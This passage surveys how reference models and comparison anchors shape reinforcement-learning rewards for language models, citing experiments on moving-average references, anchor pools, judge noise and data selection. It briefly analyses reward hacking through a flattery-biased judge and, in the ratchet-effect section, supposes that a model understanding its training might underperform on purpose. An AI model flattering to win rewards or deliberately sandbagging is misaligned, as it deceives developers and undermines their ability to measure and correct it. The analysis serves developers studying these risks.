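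It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed. Each one also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, and the team changed the data, the rewards or the number of samples between several runs. The best evidence that the resets helped is that scores on a coding benchmark dropped sharply when the team extended the first run without one. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the penalty hardly limits the optimum, since a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$. If the resets helped, they probably did so by steadying training.

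### A reference model that trails behind

A moving average avoids sudden resets. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference model's parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

They recommend $\eta = 0.99$ with an update every ten steps. If the policy stopped changing, the reference model would move halfway to it in about 690 steps.

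Their equations imply that this kind of penalty limits the policy's speed, while a fixed reference model limits the total distance it can travel. Suppose the reward keeps pushing in the same direction, the reference model updates at every step, and the penalty removes a share $c$ of the gap between the two models each time. The policy then moves at

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+c}$$

of its speed without a penalty. With $\eta = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, it moves at half speed for as long as the reward keeps pushing. With a fixed reference model, $\eta$ is 1 and the policy eventually stops.

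Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 31.2% with ordinary GRPO and 34.8% with a moving-average reference model. Accuracy reached 42.3% when they also calculated the penalty by comparing the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for many possible next words, instead of only the word the policy had chosen. The new calculation therefore accounted for most of the total gain.

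The moving average raised a smaller model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the policy didn't improve merely by repeating a narrower set of solutions. Zhang and Ba still needed a small penalty, because training collapsed without one.

### When the reward is wrong

A moving reference model lets a policy go further in whatever direction the reward favours. Suppose flattery scores 1 point more than candour because the judge is biased towards it, and the original model flatters 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a fixed reference model, the optimal policy flatters 45% of the time. After three rounds, with the reference model reset to the current policy between rounds, it flatters 98% of the time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with unreliable rewards and finds that any penalty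 towards a fixed reference model keeps the share of bad answers below 100%. That share can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the penalty weakens, and repeated resets have the same effect on the optimum as weakening the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the effect of the penalty depended on the quality of the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, using a judge model of the same size. Accuracy was 37.5% before training, 55.5% after training with a fixed reference model, and 1.9% after training with no penalty. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, accuracy was about 72% with a fixed reference model and 73% with no penalty.

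Resets also worked less well on general instructions than on summaries. With a three-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 52.8% with a fixed reference model, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with no penalty. The researchers repeated the whole process three times with a smaller model, training a new reward model each time. Resets raised the win rate by 3.9 points in the repetition that appears to have had the most accurate reward model, and lowered it by 0.5 and 2.8 points in the other two. Three repetitions are few, but the pattern matches the theory.

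A moving reference model can also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the developer notices the flattery and changes the reward so that flattery and candour earn the same reward. With the original reference model, the optimal policy goes back to flattering 10% of the time. If the developer has reset the reference model to a policy that flatters 86% of the time, the optimal policy stays at 86%. The developer would then have to penalise flattery or return to an earlier reference model. Keeping old copies is therefore useful, as is checking a policy with a separate judge before each reset.

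## Choosing, combining and rotating anchors

A developer who rewards responses by comparing them with anchors has to decide where the anchors come from, how many to use, how strong and varied they should be, what to tell the judge about them, and when to replace them. Few training experiments test any of these choices on its own. Survey researchers, exam boards and builders of game-playing systems have faced similar problems for longer, so some of the useful evidence comes from them.

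### The same batch or a fixed model

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues compared the two main sources of anchors. They started from the observation that a judge picks the better response more often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences if it writes out its reasoning before naming a winner. Yet policies trained on the judge's verdicts improve only slightly more than those trained with the reward model. They attribute this to the usual way of turning a verdict into a reward, which is to use the probability that the judge assigns to the winner's label. Once the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, this probability is often near 0 or 1, even when the two responses are close in quality.

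Their alternative scores each response by counting its wins. In one version, the judge compares the policy's eight responses to a prompt with each other, and if the verdicts form a cycle, the method searches for the ranking that overrides the fewest votes. In the other, the judge compares each response with eight anchors written by a fixed model. The table shows the results of GRPO training for an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering, with a judge of the same size.

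| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the winner's label | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the batch | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins within the batch, eight votes per pair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

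The 0.7-point gap between the two ranking methods on AlpacaEval2 is less than half the standard error, which is about 1.7 points for a win rate near 39% on the benchmark's 805 prompts. With a three-billion-parameter judge, ranking within the batch scored higher, 36.4 to 35.8. Across the paper's twelve pairs of runs, fixed anchors led on AlpacaEval2 in six, batch ranking in five, and one was a tie.

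Fixed anchors led in all twelve pairs on ArenaHardV2 and MATH-500, so they may have a real but modest advantage. They also used more comparisons, since comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64, while comparing the responses with each other takes 28. Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation, but for a group of eight that is true only with three anchors or fewer.

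Improving the judge's verdicts helped more than changing the source of the anchors. Asking the judge eight times and taking the majority verdict raised AlpacaEval2 scores by 1.3 points for batch ranking and 1.9 for fixed anchors. Replacing the smaller judge with the larger one raised them by 2.3 points for batch ranking and 3.6 for fixed anchors.

Both ranking methods have a clearer lead over the winner's probability, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor. The probability method uses a single anchor, the current policy's most predictable answer. Moving from it to eight fixed anchors changes the number of anchors, their source and the form of the reward at once.

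In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of single anchor more directly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan trips, using groups of eight plans, and varied only how the judge's comparisons produced a ranking. The model's win rate against stored plans from commercial models was 16.4% before this training. It rose to 27.8% when the judge compared every plan with one anchor from the current policy, and to 32.9% when the judge compared all the plans in a group with each other. A knockout tournament that used the anchor only to set the initial pairings reached 32.5%.

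The single anchor scored five points lower than all pairs overall, but nearly all of that gap comes from one of the five kinds of task, searching for nearby places, where it scored 41.3% against 66.3%. On the other four, the single anchor averaged 24.4% and all pairs averaged 24.5%. Each kind of task had only 50 test questions, so the experiment is weak evidence that one anchor is generally worse, but it does suggest that one anchor can be much worse on some tasks.

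A developer can also combine the two sources by adding outside anchors to the batch ranking. Suppose the judge always prefers the better response, so the eight responses beat 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the others. An anchor that ranks between the fourth and fifth responses adds a win to each of the top four, which doubles the gap between the fourth and fifth. An anchor that loses to all eight adds one win to every response, and GRPO removes this when it subtracts the group's mean. Outside anchors therefore affect this combined reward only if their quality lies within the range of the batch.

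### Number and variety

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of fixed anchors. Eight to sixteen anchors gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse. They suspect that so many anchors from a single model become redundant.

Shared errors would produce the same pattern. If a judge misreads a response, it may misread it in every comparison, and more anchors can't average that away. Suppose the judge's errors about a response have a correlation of 0.3 from one anchor to the next. Then $n$ anchors are worth only

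$$\frac{n}{1 + 0.3\,(n-1)}$$

independent ones. Eight are worth 2.6, sixteen 2.9 and 256 only 3.3. If more varied anchors reduced the correlation to 0.1, eight would be worth 4.7, more than 256 similar ones. The correlations are invented, but they show why variety can matter more than number.

Fu and colleagues found that one anchor worked about as well as ten, probably because their reward can take intermediate values even with a single anchor. When the reward is the number of wins against the anchors, one anchor allows only two reward levels and eight allow nine.

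There is little evidence on pools of different models. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained pools of language models that compete in pairs while the rest of the pool judges. On a mathematics test, pools of four, six and eight models scored 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%. With 956 problems, each score has a standard error of about one point. A larger pool also has more judges, so the experiment changed the number of competitors and the number of judges together.

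Zhao and colleagues, whose *Elo-Evolve* experiments with single opponents came up earlier, varied how a policy's opponents are drawn from a pool of three. Zhao and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating, the measure of strength that chess uses, and drew opponent $M$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-|R_{\text{policy}} - R_M|/T}$$

where $R$ is a model's rating and $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours opponents close to the policy's level. The policy started at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000, which gives these initial chances:

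| $T$ | Opponent at 1400 | Opponent at 1700 | Opponent at 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2000 | 38% | 33% | 28% |

The middle setting worked best overall. The nearly even draw gave weaker results throughout. The narrow draw gave the policy the highest final rating, 2400, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 50.8% to 43.6% late in training, when it faced only Qwen3 8B.

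Zhao and colleagues say the scores fell because Qwen3 8B itself deteriorated, but that can't be right, because they stored all the opponents' answers before training. The falling scores they cite belong to a different policy trained against Qwen3 8B. That policy more likely adapted too closely to one opponent, though there is only one curve for each setting, so chance may have played a part.

The earlier evidence favours an anchor that the policy beats about half the time and a judge that can't tell which text is the anchor.

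### Anchors that hold a scale in place

Survey researchers use anchors to compare people who use a rating scale differently. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues described anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. This order reversed once the researchers placed each answer relative to that respondent's ratings of the vignettes.

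The same idea works for responses. Suppose a strict rater scores three fixed anchors at 2, 4 and 6 and a new response at 5, while a lenient rater scores the anchors at 5, 7 and 9 and the response at 8. The raw scores differ by three points, but both raters place the response between the second and third anchors. Counting the anchors that a response beats, as Wang and colleagues do, also removes this kind of difference between raters. Vignettes work only if people understand them in the same way and judge them by the same standard as everything else. Showing raters an anchor can also change the ratings they give.

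In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use "anchors" to mean two quality thresholds, one low and one high, rather than rival responses. Their reward model predicts an average score for each response and a standard deviation that represents disagreement between raters. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

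Labels for whether a response passes each threshold fix the scale. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, scores follow a normal distribution, and one response passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 16%. Its scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes them 69% and 31% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 2, so raters disagree about it more.

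On one preference dataset, the thresholds raised the reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. Half the labels worked nearly as well as all of them. Policies trained with PPO on these reward models kept improving or held steady, while two of the three alternatives soon led to reward hacking. But the labels came from a strong reward model or from DeepSeek judges, and the alternatives had no access to them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra judgements themselves, regardless of their effect on the scale.

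Subtracting an anchor's score can also destroy a useful scale. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied the practice of scoring responses to many prompts and keeping the best to train another model. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the highest-scoring 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve reference responses that two small models wrote.

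Subtracting a prompt's reference average can't change which of its four responses ranks highest, but it did change which responses made the final selection. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six reward models. Without the subtraction, the selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. About a quarter of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, and the subtraction removed part of that information.

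The size of the loss depended on which model wrote the references. With six references from Qwen alone, helpfulness fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points compared with the mixed set of twelve. References from a third model, Phi, caused a smaller loss than those from either of the other two. These results are evidence about data selection, not reward training, where a number that depends only on the prompt usually doesn't change the target. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models trained on data selected in the two ways.

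### Linking old anchors to new ones

Exam boards have to compare scores from different years even though the questions change. One solution is to repeat some questions, called linking items, in both years' papers. If the two years' pupils do equally well on the shared questions but the second year's pupils do five points worse on the rest, the new questions were probably harder, and the board can adjust for that.

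A developer can link anchors in the same way by comparing one version of the policy with both the old set and the new one. If that version beats the old anchors 90% of the time and the new ones 55%, then by the Bradley-Terry formula it leads the old anchors by 2.2 points and the new ones by 0.2, so the new anchors are 2.0 points stronger. A later version that beats the new anchors 65% of the time leads them by 0.6 points and the old ones by 2.6.

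Errors build up along such a chain. If each of the two win rates comes from 200 comparisons, the estimated step between the sets has a standard error of about 0.28 points. After ten similar replacements, the standard error of the total is about 0.9 points. Keeping a few anchors throughout training avoids this build-up, but once the policy wins 99% of comparisons with the oldest anchors, those comparisons give little information about its current level. It therefore makes sense to keep anchors from several stages of training.

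The judge can change too, especially if it is a commercial model that its maker updates. A developer can detect this by storing a few hundred old pairs of responses and having the judge compare them again from time to time, much as researchers use repeated items to detect drift in human raters. If the verdicts shift more than they do when the same judge repeats the comparisons, the judge has changed, and a higher win rate may not mean a better policy.

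### Pools of past opponents

Game-playing systems that learn by playing themselves can forget how to beat older strategies. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI Five avoided this. The system, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Each past version had a quality score, which fell when the current version beat it. When the system was improving quickly, old versions soon had very low scores. When progress slowed, it faced a wider variety of past versions.

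*TStarBot-X* (2020) explains that playing against past versions approximates fictitious self-play, a method from game theory that can lead towards a Nash equilibrium. In this method, each new version learns to beat the whole history of earlier ones.

But a small share of old opponents may not stop a cycle. In the earlier cycle of three answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the latest version always answers A, switching to C raises the win rate against it from 50% to 70%. If a fifth of the comparisons are instead with an equal mix of all three answers, switching still raises the overall win rate to 66%. The incentive to switch disappears only when all the comparisons are with the mix.

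AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate pool and defeated professional players. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes its league of agents, in which the main agents play each other and past versions. Main exploiters train only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. The system chooses opponents by win rate. In a simple version of this rule, a policy faces old opponents in proportion to how often it loses to them, so one that beats three opponents 95%, 80% and 50% of the time would face them in 7%, 27% and 67% of games.

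These results don't transfer directly to writing. The rules of StarCraft determine who has won, but in writing a judge picks the winner, and a judge that overrates long answers does so against every opponent, so a larger pool doesn't correct the bias. Cycles also seem less common in language models' verdicts than in complex games. An exploiter could still help the developer find where the judge fails by searching for poor responses that beat the current policy.

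### Three rules for replacing anchors

**Drawing anchors at random** from a pool keeps the policy from adapting to a single anchor, but it can make rewards noisy. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and the anchors in the pool score 0 and 3. If the better response is compared with the strong anchor and the worse one with the weak anchor, their chances of winning are 27% and 73%, so the reward usually favours the worse response. This pairing occurs a quarter of the time when each response gets a separate draw. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing one anchor per prompt and using it for the whole group of responses, which requires no extra computation.

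**Promotion after a win** replaces an anchor once the policy beats it, as in *Writing-RL*'s schedule. A policy can be promoted by luck, since one that wins only 30% of comparisons has an 83% chance of at least one win in five attempts. A developer could instead require at least six wins in a group of eight responses, which would give that policy about a 1% chance of promotion per group and a policy that wins 80% of the time an 80% chance. Moving back to an easier anchor after repeated losses would correct the remaining mistaken promotions.

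**A fixed timetable** replaces anchors after a set number of steps, regardless of the verdicts. This means lucky verdicts can't trigger a replacement, but a win rate of 60% means something different after each change. New anchors can also arrive before the policy has improved enough for them, and anchors taken from the policy itself share its faults.

Some systems combine the rules. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaStar's main exploiters joined the pool after reaching a high win rate or after a certain number of steps. The step limit keeps the pool growing even when an agent is stuck. Hahn and colleagues compared four ways of matching opponents by strength. The methods' scores ranged only from 86.1% to 87.8%, and three methods ran for two rounds while the fourth ran for eight. No training experiment has compared the three rules above with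 everything else equal.

### The ratchet effect

When anchors improve with the policy, success makes later rewards harder to earn. People in that position may work less hard than they could. Suppose a salesperson earns €10 for every sale above a target, and the manager sets next year's target at this year's sales. One more sale this year earns €10 but reduces next year's bonus by €10. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980.

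An ordinary policy gradient gives no direct incentive of this kind. It weights each response by the reward it received against the anchor in use at the time. It leaves out the lower rewards that later responses get against a better anchor, so the update never penalises a good answer for raising the standard.

Wang and colleagues argue for fixed anchors partly because drawing anchors from the current policy adds a second term to the gradient, for the policy's effect on its own anchors. The exact gradient of the average reward includes this term, but standard training leaves it out. Including it would stop learning altogether, because a policy that competes with its own current version wins half the time however good it is. The exact gradient is therefore zero, and the second term cancels the first.

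They did not compare fixed and moving anchors in training. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a policy trained against its own current version beat one trained against a fixed model. But moving the anchor makes old rewards misleading when a critic learns from them or when they are reused with stored samples.

A policy could still have an incentive to hold back if the developer trained it on its total reward across several anchor updates, because weak early answers could lead to higher reward later. Choosing between training runs by their final win rate against their own anchors would have a similar effect, since it favours runs that raised their anchors least. A model that understood its training might also hold back on purpose. Each weak answer would lower its immediate reward, but if the model almost never tried a better one, training would have nothing better to reinforce.

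### Testing against unseen anchors

A rising win rate against the training anchors can be misleading. In the *Elo-Evolve* experiment, the setting with the highest rating inside the pool was the one whose AlpacaEval win rate collapsed. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found a sharper contrast among agents trained for a card game. Agents trained with a guaranteed minimum share of games against fixed opponents did best on all three measures against outside opponents, but their average rank was 17.7 out of 20 when the trained agents played each other. Agents trained with the same pool but without the guarantee did worst against the language models used as outside opponents.

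A direct test for language models would use three sets of anchors, A, B and C, of similar strength but from different models. The developer trains some policies against A and others against B, with the same starting model, prompts, judge and number of steps. A different judge then compares every policy with all three sets on new prompts. Invented results might look like this:

| Anchors in the test | Win rate after training on A | Win rate after training on B |
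|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% |
| B | 61% | 69% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

Here each policy does about eight points better than the other against its own anchors, but the two do equally well against the unseen set. That would be good evidence that the policies had adapted to particular anchors. If they had learned general quality, the columns would be nearly the same. Detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes about 1,500 comparisons per policy. It also takes several training runs per anchor set to distinguish an effect of the anchors from ordinary variation between runs.

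Unseen anchors don't reveal faults that the judge overlooks in every comparison. The test also needs absolute criteria that a checker can apply to one response at a time, such as the number of false claims, the share of instructions followed and the length. If the win rate against C and the number of false claims both rise, the policy has probably learned to produce what judges prefer, and changing the anchors is unlikely to fix that.

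### From suspected failure to anchor choice

| Suspected failure | Change to try | Does it rest on training experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every response wins | Stronger anchors, or ranking within the batch | Partly: stronger anchors helped in some runs, by small amounts |
| Nearly every response loses | Weaker anchors, or a reward for narrow losses | Partly: very strong references did harm in one experiment |
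| The policy beats its training anchors but not unseen ones | Anchors from several models, with some past versions | Partly: mostly games, plus one language-model experiment |
| Verdicts are noisy | Several votes per pair, and 8 to 16 anchors if the reward counts wins | Yes: one study |
| Random anchors reverse the order of responses | The same anchor for every response to a prompt | No: deduction |
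| A lucky win promotes an anchor too early | Several wins before promotion, and a way back down | No: deduction |
| Outputs bunch just above the anchor | Anchors spread out in quality | No: deduction, and bunching in people |
| Responses copy the anchor's style | A judge that doesn't know which text is the anchor | No: human listeners |
| The best response changes with the anchor | A deliberate mix of anchors, with results for each | No: deduction and tests of model judges |
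| Win rates from different periods aren't comparable | Some permanent anchors, and repeated comparisons of old pairs | No: exams and surveys |
| Selecting data across prompts favours poor responses | Scores without the reference average subtracted | No: data-selection tests |
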